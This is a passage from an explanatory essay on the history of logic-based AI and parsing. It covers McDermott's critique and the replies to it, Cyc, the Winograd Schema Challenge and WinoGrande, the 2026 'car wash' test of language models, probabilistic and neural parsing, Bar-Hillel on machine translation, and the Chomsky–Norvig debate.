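The journal published replies from colleagues, and other responses circulated as drafts. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, joked about disillusioned Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than any born conservative, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to be quite like them. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another draft from McCarthy's files, gives a more substantial defence. It argues that the important question is whether a program can usefully carry out an inference as a deduction,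 even if people make it some other way. People could see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles long before geometers could deduce it from axioms, and nobody could deduce what a computer program does until researchers had invented a formal semantics for programming languages. Each advance took years of work on foundations, and the draft expects the same of everyday physics. Reiter solved the narrow frame problem this way four years later, but nobody has had similar success with everyday knowledge as a whole.

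The unsigned notes also contain a challenge. Logicists would keep working, and "the only real way to beat us is to think of a different way" that was much better and wasn't logic in disguise. Language models are the obvious candidate for that different way.

Other colleagues thought McDermott had blamed the wrong thing. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning isn't deduction. Reasoning is something an agent does, and some of it wastes time, so agents with the same beliefs may reason well or badly depending on their motivations. But Doyle still wanted researchers to state an agent's preferences and plans exactly, as well as its beliefs, before programming it.

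Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, complained that McDermott did not go far enough. They argued that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help find one. They also rejected the plan of writing the knowledge down first. In their experience with expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules of thumb, much of the knowledge wasn't in any textbook. Builders discovered what was missing by letting the specialist work with the program and comparing how the two behaved. If this is right, even people who have the knowledge can't write it all down in advance.

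Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft reply, found McDermott's analysis somewhat superficial and blamed inconsistency and conflict. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, explained why inconsistency is so damaging. People have beliefs that contradict one another, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese." If the knowledge base also contains "it is not raining," it follows that the moon is made of cheese. A single contradiction therefore makes the whole knowledge base meaningless by the standards of logic. Birnbaum nevertheless credited the logicists, and Hayes's manifesto in particular, with establishing that the content of knowledge deserves study apart from the programs that use it.

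### What a language can express, and how fast a program can reason in it

Levesque and Ronald Brachman studied a difficulty that would remain even if somebody supplied all the sentences. The more a language can express, the longer a program may need to work out what follows from sentences in it.

An ordinary database can record that Ann works in Leeds, and a program can answer questions by looking up such facts. The database has no direct way to record that Ann works in Leeds or York, or that somebody in the office speaks Welsh, when nobody knows which one. First-order logic can express both, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of sentences in this logic, whether a given conclusion follows.

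Levesque and Brachman looked for the point between these extremes at which reasoning becomes hard. In one small language, a description can say that someone belongs to a class (is a doctor), has at least one of something (has a child), or has only things of a certain kind (any children they have are doctors). A description can also combine these. The task is to decide whether everyone who fits one description must also fit another. A program can do this by comparing the descriptions part by part, in time that grows with the square of their length.

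They then added one device, which lets a description pick out some of a person's children by a further condition. Suppose that two things are true of Ann:

- All her children who have a pet are doctors.
- All her children whose pets are all dogs are doctors.

It follows that all her children are doctors. Those with pets are doctors by the first statement, and those without are doctors by the second, because a child with no pets has no pet that isn't a dog. A program that compares the parts one by one would miss this, because reaching the conclusion requires considering the two cases separately. With n such independent splits, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Levesque and Brachman proved that a fast method for this slightly richer language would yield a fast method for satisfiability.

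Designers can therefore keep a language weak, or make it expressive and accept that some questions will take too long. Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that weak languages leave out definitions that users need, so that knowledge ends up outside the system. Weak languages have still proved useful for some subjects. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with several hundred thousand concepts, relies on one, and programs can classify all of its concepts quickly. Common sense suits weak languages much less, because it is full of statements that use "either", "someone" and "unless".

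### Cyc

Douglas Lenat chose an expressive language for Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense, which he began in 1984. According to Quanta Magazine, the initial aim was to encode the background knowledge behind 400 encyclopedia articles. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the whole job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. More than three decades after the project began, Cyc had over 25 million assertions, a hundred times the number of rules he had estimated, although many are simple facts and not rules.

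Cyc could make connections that a search for matching words would miss. In one demonstration, a user asked for a picture of a happy person, and Cyc found one with the caption "a man watching his daughter learn to walk". It made the connection in steps that a user could inspect, using rules to the effect that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something.

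Lenat told Communications of the ACM that people easily follow statements with beliefs, desires and expectations nested five or more deep, and that Cyc's language had to express such statements. Reasoning in such a language is slow, as Levesque and Brachman would have predicted. Lenat said that over 35 years his team found about 1,000 ways to speed it up.

Millions of sentences by many writers were also bound to conflict, so Cyc's builders divided them into microtheories, bundles of sentences that share a set of assumptions. "Dracula is a vampire" is true in the microtheory of Bram Stoker's novel, while "vampires don't exist" is true in a microtheory of the real world. A microtheory can inherit sentences from more general ones, so nobody has to repeat in the Dracula microtheory that people have necks. Contradictory sentences do no harm if they are in microtheories that a program doesn't use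 together. But someone has to decide where each sentence belongs, and the program has to choose the right microtheories for each question, which is close to Dreyfus's problem of identifying the context.

Cyc's rules also had endless exceptions, as in the qualification problem, and the meaning of words depends on context. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a waiter who says "Are you still working on that?" is asking a diner about eating but a cook about cooking.

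Lenat's company, Cycorp, found military and medical customers, but Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that Cyc had had comparatively little impact on AI research. Outsiders could not easily judge Cyc because most of it was proprietary, and Cycorp withdrew the free public version in 2017. Lenat died in 2023, and the company continued after his death. He had forecast that Cyc would be learning mainly by reading in the 1990s, but it never reached that stage.

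### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque also devised the best-known test of whether a program has common sense. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. A Winograd schema, which owes its name to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

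The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [large/small].

The trophy fits in the suitcase only if size(trophy) ≤ capacity(suitcase). In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" must be the trophy, because a trophy that is too large makes the inequality false, while a large suitcase makes the inequality easier to satisfy. If "large" is replaced with "small", the same reasoning shows that "it" is the suitcase.

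Levesque paired the sentences to defeat statistical shortcuts. The program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so on average it is right half the time. Only the word that changes can help, and the schema writers tried to exclude pairs in which that word gives the answer away. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, which is not a valid schema because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast also fails, because texts often mention racing cars and speed together. Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

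The only competition, held in 2016, tested six systems on 60 other pronoun questions, mostly from published texts. Most entrants had coded the knowledge needed for the published examples into their systems, which did no better than chance on new ones. According to the organisers' web page, also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize or reached the second round. In 2019, programs were close to the human accuracy of around 95 per cent.

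| Date | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun questions at the competition | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 sentences from the schemas | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | the first 273 of these sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | schemas recast as "does this second sentence follow?" | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | the first 273 sentences again | 90.1% |

The 2018 score is from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others are from Kocijan and colleagues. The 2019 systems used language models already trained on large amounts of text. A common method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which version the model assigns the higher probability. Researchers often trained the model further on similar questions.

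### Cues in the data

Keisuke Sakaguchi, Choi and colleagues suspected that models were passing without common sense, and they built a larger test called WinoGrande to find out. Online workers wrote about 44,000 questions, with random topics as prompts to keep them varied, and other workers checked them. Sakaguchi's group then used a procedure called AfLite to remove questions that a program could answer from accidental patterns in the workers' writing:

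1. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers.
2. The procedure trains 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of the questions, using only these numbers.
3. Each classifier answers the questions outside its own sample.
4. The procedure removes up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers most often get right, if they are right at least three-quarters of the time, and returns to the second step. It stops when it finds too few such questions.

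About 12,000 questions were left after filtering. People scored 94 per cent on the test and the best model scored 79.1 per cent. The gap suggests that cues had inflated earlier scores, but the filter can't separate a cue from real knowledge that the language model has encoded in the numbers. It removes whatever is easy for that kind of model, so a lower score is partly a result of the selection. Kocijan and colleagues say that many WinoGrande questions are flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules. The 90.1 per cent score on the original schemas came from a model trained on WinoGrande.

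Those schemas contained cues too. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent progress came from such cues, lenient scoring and leakage from the training data. Scoring single sentences is lenient because a program that ignores the changing word still gets one of each pair right. When Elazar's group corrected for these problems, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

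Simple associations alone can't explain the high scores. A program that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed the other 236 would average 155 out of 273, or 57 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues also note that Elazar's group studied only models with extra training on labelled examples. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without such training and with no examples in its prompt. OpenAI found that 45 per cent of the sentences might overlap with GPT-3's training text, but the model scored only 2.6 points lower on the rest.

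It's also unclear whether using statistics is cheating. Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's creators, told Communications of the ACM that large collections of text contain the information needed to resolve these pronouns, and that this information reflects part of people's common sense. A program that has learned from text that large things don't fit into small ones has learned something true. Morgenstern still thought the systems of that time clearly lacked common sense, which would also involve connecting ideas that are far apart in a text or absent from it.

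Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately measure common sense. They had assumed that because people need common sense to resolve these pronouns, computers would too. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. If he was right, learning got around the test as well as the formal problem, and the high scores are weak evidence of common sense. A model might use the fact about large and small things to resolve a pronoun but fail to use it when planning how to pack a suitcase.

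The 2022 assessment is partly out of date. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test than resolving pronouns would be to have a system answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely.

### COMET

Choi had already moved to a task in which the model writes its own answers. Her group at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington collected everyday knowledge in Atomic, a set of short English descriptions of events, their causes and their effects. They then trained a language model, COMET, on it to write inferences about events that aren't in the collection. Given "PersonX gives PersonY some pills", for example, COMET inferred that PersonX wanted to help. Human judges found 77.5 per cent of its new inferences plausible, against 86 per cent for entries written by people.

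COMET could also handle ungrammatical input. When a Quanta Magazine journalist typed "Daddy goed to work", COMET inferred that Daddy wanted to make money. Choi remarked that Cyc would have needed someone to enter "goed" by hand. COMET still depended on people writing knowledge down, but they could use ordinary English, and their entries didn't have to be complete or consistent. Unlike deduction, COMET could not guarantee that its conclusions followed from its premises. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, objected that its guesses were decent but not consistent, and Choi agreed that it relied on surface patterns.

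### Slips that remain in 2026

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande. People score 94 per cent and some of the questions are flawed, so the test can measure little further progress. The clearest evidence of remaining failures comes from questions that people share because models get them wrong.

One such question spread in early 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. They should drive, because the car has to be there. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports a typical wrong answer, which recommended walking because starting the car and finding a spot would take longer.

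For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a service that gives access to many models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 were right. Wunderlich then ran every model ten times, and only five were right consistently, according to his post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the Llama and Mistral models failed. In a comparison group of about 10,000 people, 71.5 per cent correctly chose driving, so most of the models did worse than people.

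The results also depend on settings and wording. One user found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer when it could reason at length first, whereas GPT-5.2 still recommended walking. When the user added that the car was at home, GPT-5.2 recommended driving and explained that the car had to get to the car wash. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it to the original question, probably because advice to walk short distances is common in its training text and the question resembles a request for such advice.

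McCarthy's advice taker would have made the opposite kind of error. It would reach the right conclusion every time if it had been given a sentence stating that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, but never without that sentence. A language model can reach the conclusion without being given the sentence, but it may miss the requirement on one run and apply it on the next.

This test is not enough to estimate a general error rate. Seven correct answers in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. People also picked the question because models failed it, so the test is closer to a search for bad cases than to the representative sample of everyday questions that an average-case figure would require. Repeating the test on newer models wouldn't settle the matter either, since the question and its answer are now all over the web and may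 be in their training data.

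## Parsing: finding the structure of a sentence

A parser is a program that takes in a sentence and gives out its grammatical structure. For "the cat chased the mouse", the output might look like this:

[S [NP the cat] [VP chased [NP the mouse]]]

Each pair of brackets encloses a phrase. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Phrases can contain other phrases, so linguists usually draw the structure as a tree. For decades, many programs that translated texts or answered questions began by parsing each sentence, because the tree shows which words belong together and therefore who did what to whom.

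Grammar looked easier to formalise than common sense, since a language seems to have far fewer rules than everyday life has facts. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to study grammars as mathematical objects. One kind, the context-free grammar, is a list of rules for building phrases out of smaller parts:

S → NP VP

VP → V NP

VP → VP PP

NP → Det N

NP → NP PP

PP → P NP

V, N and P are verbs, nouns and prepositions, Det is a word such as "the", and PP is a prepositional phrase such as "with the telescope". The rule VP → V NP allows a verb phrase to consist of a verb and a noun phrase. Once the rules are written, parsing is the exactly defined task of finding every tree they permit. The hard parts turned out to be writing enough rules and choosing among the trees.

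### Too few rules and too many trees

A hand-written grammar could work well on the sentences its author had in mind, but constructions the author had left out kept turning up in open text, such as newspapers. The linguist Edward Sapir had remarked in 1921 that "all grammars leak". For example, dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, as in "the earth quaked", but the computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, points out that someone has written "It quaked her bowels". A grammar writer can dismiss this as a mistake or let such verbs take objects, but the second choice admits many sentences that no English speaker would accept.

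Loosening the rules also gave the parser more analyses of sentences it could already handle, and there were too many of those to begin with. In "saw the man with the telescope", the telescope may be what someone used to see the man, or it may be something the man has. The grammar above permits both trees, and the number grows quickly with each further phrase:

| Prepositional phrases | Example | Analyses |
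|---|---|---|
| 1 | saw the man with the telescope | 2 |
| 2 | saw the man in the park with the telescope | 5 |
| 3 | saw the man on the bench in the park with the telescope | 14 |
| 4 | saw the man in the coat on the bench in the park with the telescope | 42 |

Take the example with two phrases. "In the park" can belong to the seeing or to the man, and "with the telescope" can belong to the seeing, the man or the park. That makes six combinations. One of them is impossible because the branches of the tree would cross: if "in the park" belongs to the seeing, "with the telescope" can't reach back past it to the man. So there are five. These totals are Catalan numbers, a series well known in mathematics. With k prepositional phrases and n = k + 1, the number of analyses is

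C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For four phrases, n is 5 and the formula gives 252 − 210 = 42.

In 1982 Church and Patil reported in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* that their parser behaved exactly as this mathematics predicts. Their main example was "Put the block in the box on the table". Because "put" needs a place, one phrase has to go with the verb, so the number of trees is the one the table gives for one fewer phrase. For a sentence with nine prepositional phrases, their parser found 4,862 trees. Words with several uses add more. If a sentence has five analyses with "total" as a noun and two with it as a verb, the parser returns all seven.

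Parsing remained feasible despite the large number of trees. The parser that Church and Patil used kept a chart, a table that records which kinds of phrase each stretch of words can form. The program works out each stretch once and reuses the entry, so its running time grows only with the cube of the sentence's length, and the chart stores thousands of trees compactly. But a translation program needs the one tree the writer meant. People use what they know about telescopes, parks and men to pick that tree, without noticing the others.

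### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University, thought this need for knowledge made good machine translation unattainable. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen may be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose between the two meanings. Parsing doesn't help, because the sentence has the same tree under both. Readers choose the playpen because they know toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.

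Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had proposed that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for a reader who already has the relevant knowledge. He gave another pair of examples to show how neighbouring words can mislead. A program that has learned to read "pen" as a writing tool when "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

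Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the knowledge. He wrote that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious scheme for making a machine infer the same things in the same circumstances. McCarthy had described his advice taker two years earlier but had not built it.

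Bar-Hillel granted that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But as long as they turn up sometimes, nobody can rely on the machine to match a qualified translator, and a person has to check its output. He also warned against judging by early progress. A program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. It would seem to have done nearly all the work, but four of the words could still have three possible translations each, which makes 81 combinations. He called this the "80% fallacy" and argued that the last fifth of the job takes many times the effort of the rest, and that some of it can't be done at all. Bar-Hillel (1962) later wrote that the quality of fully autonomous translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

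Machine translation now works much as Weaver suggested, without anyone having to write an encyclopedia for it. A neural network trained on large amounts of text computes each word of the translation from the whole passage, so "little John", "toy box" and "was in" all influence the word it chooses for "pen". Current language models can usually translate Little John's story correctly, but this is weak evidence, because linguists have discussed the sentence for over sixty years and the answer is probably in the training text. The high scores on Winograd schemas, some of which also depend on the sizes of things, are better evidence. Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could make such choices.

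His point about checking has lasted better. It concerns the worst case, so a high average score doesn't refute it. Readers who want the gist of a foreign news story accept an occasional wrong word, but people still commonly have a translator check machine translations of contracts or the instructions on a medicine. Human translators also make mistakes, so his standard was never perfection. The reply that alignment needs more reliability than parsing has the same form as his argument.

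### Choosing a tree by its probability

If a sentence has many possible trees, a program can rank them by probability. A probabilistic context-free grammar gives every rule a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for one kind of phrase add up to 1. A programmer can estimate these probabilities from sentences that people have parsed by hand. If 30 per cent of the verb phrases in the collection consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, then VP → VP PP gets the probability 0.3. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules.

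Here are some invented figures for the grammar above:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| VP → V NP | 0.7 |
| VP → VP PP | 0.3 |
| NP → Det N | 0.8 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.2 |
| PP → P NP | 1.0 |

Each word also has a probability, but the words are the same in both trees, so we can leave them out. If "with the telescope" goes with "saw", the tree uses VP → VP PP, VP → V NP, PP → P NP, and NP → Det N twice:

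0.3 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1344

If it goes with "the man", the tree uses NP → NP PP in place of VP → VP PP, and everything else stays the same:

0.2 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0896

The grammar therefore favors the reading in which someone used the telescope to see the man, by 0.3 to 0.2, and most people would agree. If the sentence has a moustache instead of a telescope, the probability of the noun changes by the same factor in both trees. The comparison is still 0.3 to 0.2, so the program chooses the reading in which someone used a moustache to see the man. Since the two trees differ in a single rule, a plain probabilistic grammar attaches the phrase the same way whatever the words are. Better estimates can't fix this, because if the two probabilities were reversed, the grammar would get the moustache right and the telescope wrong.

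Researchers repaired the fault in the 1990s with lexicalised models, in which each phrase carries its most important word, its head. The program no longer asks how often verb phrases in general take a prepositional phrase. It uses an estimate for this verb and this noun. Again with invented figures:

| Phrase | Probability of modifying "saw" | Probability of modifying "man" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
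| with the telescope | 0.004 | 0.001 | saw |
| with the moustache | 0.0001 | 0.005 | man |

These numbers contain a little of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. They link telescopes with seeing and moustaches with men, but don't include the reasons for those links.

Lexicalised models need far more data. Ten thousand heads and ten thousand nouns make a hundred million pairs, most of which never occur in any hand-parsed collection of sentences. When a pair was missing, the programs used coarser counts, such as how often "saw" takes a phrase beginning with "with", whatever the noun, or how often verbs in general do.

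### The Penn Treebank and thirty years of scores

Most of the counts for English came from the Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and two colleagues described in 1993. Its annotators marked the phrases in every sentence of a collection of text, much of it from newspapers. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives its size as one million words. Researchers agreed to train their parsers on the same sections and test them on another, section 23, so their scores are comparable across decades.

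The usual measure compares the parser's phrases with the annotators'. A phrase counts as correct if it covers the same words and has the same label. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found, and the F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the parser attaches "with the moustache" to the verb. The correct tree has five phrases: the whole verb phrase, "the man with the moustache", "the man", "with the moustache" and "the moustache". The parser also returns five, but with "saw the man" in place of "the man with the moustache". Four of the five match, so precision, recall and F are all 80 per cent, even though the analysis gets the sentence's meaning wrong.

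Leading lexicalised parsers scored about 88 in the late 1990s. The later figures below are from *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026), which distinguishes networks designed for parsing from general ones that treat parsing as translating a sentence into a tree.

| Year | Parser | F-score |
|---|---|---|
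| 2015 | a general network | 88.3 |
| 2017 | several general networks combined | 91.5 |
| 2018 | several combined, with a language model to rank the results | 94.32 |
| 2019 | a parsing network built on the language model BERT | 95.59 |
| 2020 | a parsing network built on the language model XLNet | 96.40 |
| 2026 | the general network BART, with further training on the treebank | 96.24 |

The general network of 2015 did no better than the parsers of the 1990s. Much of the later gain came with models that had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on any trees. That text contains many of the word pairs missing from the treebank. Scores have hardly changed since 2020.

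The F-score measures accuracy on phrases, so a parser that scores 96 can get fewer than 96 per cent of sentences entirely right. If errors were independent, it would parse a sentence with twenty phrases correctly only 44 per cent of the time (0.96²⁰). The true share is probably higher, because one wrong attachment often spoils several phrases at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer sentences.

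The scores also depend on the kind of text. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, trained the Berkeley Neural Parser, a standard system from 2018, on the Penn Treebank. It scored 95.82 on the usual test but 87.43 on a thousand sentences of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews, so the distribution shift tripled its distance from a perfect score.

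### Formal work inside the statistical parsers

These parsers still used a grammar, though a probabilistic one. Programs extracted its rules from the treebank, so nobody had to write them one by one, but the kinds of phrase and the idea of a rule came from linguists. The parsers also still needed a chart to find the most probable tree without listing all the others.

Neural networks made some of this unnecessary. The Berkeley parser has no grammar rules. Its network scores each possible label for each stretch of words, and a chart algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score. Researchers still use such parsers to study language. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models*, for instance, used the Berkeley parser in 2025 to help count which kinds of phrase occur with each verb.

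The 2026 system of Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid also drops the chart. It copies the sentence word by word and inserts marks where phrases begin and end. For "the cat chased the mouse", it opens a sentence and a noun phrase, writes "the cat", closes the noun phrase, opens a verb phrase, and so on. The network has no stored rules about which marks may follow which, and an early mistake can cause later ones. It did less well on German treebanks, which contain many phrases whose parts are separated, like "what" and "do" in "What should I do?" An earlier network with built-in information about the tree-building steps scored higher there.

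Even this system depends on the annotators, who had to decide how to analyse every construction that came up in a million words. They could do so only because linguists had already worked out categories and tests for them. In effect, the annotators did write down a grammar of English, as a long list of examples. Their decisions also affect models trained on text from outside the treebank. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), for example, used the Berkeley parser to produce trees for new text and then trained other models on those trees.

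### Language models and the trees they don't produce

A language model that translates a letter or answers a question takes in text and produces text. No parser runs first, and the model's designers don't train it on treebank labels. This fully sidesteps the parsing problem, since the model never has to output a tree.

The model may still represent the structure internally. To test this, researchers train a small program to predict a sentence's structure from the model's internal numbers, or they change those numbers and check whether the output changes as it should if the numbers encode the structure. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, conclude from this work that language models represent phrases within phrases, but that their implicit trees can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

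One example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The dog that can swim is barking" into a question, they move "is" to the front. They don't move "can", although it comes first, because it belongs to the smaller clause "that can swim". In 2018 researchers found that neural networks trained on this task learned to rely on word order. In 2025 another group used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and the network learned to rely on structure. The earlier failure was therefore due to how researchers trained the networks, not a limit on what networks could learn.

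Language models have done much worse when researchers ask for the tree itself. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five parsed examples and asked it to parse the test sentences of the Penn Treebank. It scored 73.38, more than twenty points below the Berkeley parser. GPT-3.5 scored 66.60, and the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, scored 11.64. The models' trees were too flat, with words left side by side that the annotators had grouped into smaller phrases. The models also sometimes added words that weren't in the sentence. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 parsed five other kinds of text poorly and sometimes returned brackets that don't form a tree.

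The score of 73 probably understates how well GPT-4 can parse sentences. The Berkeley parser had learned the annotators' conventions from the whole training set, while GPT-4 had to guess them from five examples. Zhang's group checked each part of GPT-4's trees against the rules in the treebank. When a part matched no rule, they showed the model similar rules with examples and asked it to try again. Its score rose to 83.50. As with the blocks and crates of ProRAC, the model did better when researchers restored some of the formal apparatus. All these models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

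Newer models have had mixed results on smaller tests. *Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, first posted in 2023 and later revised to cover newer systems) describes a test in which four models drew trees for "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. Only one model, apparently OpenAI's o1, drew trees that properly showed the difference. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, passed tests that depend on surface patterns but failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure.

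Other researchers think these tests are unfair. One of Murphy's questions was whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both an alien creature and the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy's group had wanted and noted an assumption behind it. They acknowledge that a single prompt proves little. Murphy's group also faulted a model for failing to draw a tree, in the style of Chomsky's recent theory, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". The sentence is a strange choice because it has three subjects and only two verbs. Most fluent English speakers couldn't draw such a tree either, and Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) rejects the inference that a model lacks grammatical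 structure if it draws trees badly.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) proposes using a language model to determine what each prepositional phrase belongs to before applying the formal grammar. The model would resolve the ambiguity using its knowledge about telescopes and moustaches, and the grammar would then produce an exact structure that a program can reason with. The evidence is still thin, because the test of attachment used only 20 sentences.

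### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

Chomsky never accepted that predicting language well is the same as explaining it. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he said that people who build statistical models consider a model successful if it approximates "unanalyzed data", and he thought this notion of success was new in the history of science. In his view, a science should find the principles that explain the data, and he had once compared merely gathering observations to collecting butterflies.

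Norvig, who had spent about fourteen years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before switching to probabilities, replied to Chomsky at length. Part of the reply concerns Chomsky's older arguments that statistics couldn't even describe grammar. In 1957 Chomsky had observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse are not, although neither had ever occurred. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence useless, because every new sentence would have probability zero. Statistical models avoid this problem by reserving some probability for what they haven't seen. Norvig trained a crude model on books published before 1955, and it assigned Chomsky's sentence a probability about 10,000 times higher than the reversed one.

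Chomsky had a stronger argument about agreement at a distance. "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment" is correct and "She never, ever, ever fiddle" is not, however many times "ever" occurs. If a model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, enough repetitions will put "she" out of its range. Norvig grants this, but the argument applies only to models of that kind. A probabilistic grammar works on trees, in which the subject and the verb phrase are next to each other.

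Chomsky and others also relied on a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Suppose that someone picks a context-free language, reads out sentences from it, and then asks a learner which of a hundred new sentences belong to it. Gold proved that no strategy guarantees a perfect score, however long the learner listens. Chomsky took this as a sign that children must be born with much of their grammar. Norvig answers that children don't need a perfect score, and that by 1969 J. J. Horning had proved that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free languages to within an arbitrarily small error. Gold's theorem is correct, but the task it rules out is stricter than the one that children and programs face. Any impossibility theorem cited against a learned system, including in alignment, raises the same question of whether the system has to do the task that the theorem rules out.

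Norvig concedes more about explanation. He compares the rule "I before E except after C" with statistics from a trillion words of English. The rule is right about 75 per cent of the time, and would be right 79 per cent of the time without the exception. A table of the probabilities of all four-letter sequences could be ten times more accurate, but it wouldn't explain how English spelling works. He defends such models by arguing that accurate description has always been part of science, and that a model's success in practice is evidence, though not proof, that something in it is correct. He also thinks that studying how people produce sentences misled Chomsky. A speaker knows what she means, but a listener has to work out the most likely meaning from noisy and ambiguous sounds, which is a problem about probability.

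Norvig argues convincingly that statistics can capture grammatical facts, which is enough to support the claim that learned systems can do the work parsers were built to do. But his argument doesn't show that a network that predicts language well helps anyone understand language better. That understanding could matter to anyone who wants to know in advance where the network will fail.

Linguists are still arguing about this. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2026) writes that the success of large models may lead one to conclude that Chomsky's school no longer sets the agenda. He also complains that the school's current theory still lacks consistency after thirty years. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2026) reply that he compares things with different goals. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models don't replace linguistic theories, and that researchers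 need linguistic concepts even to describe what the models have learned.

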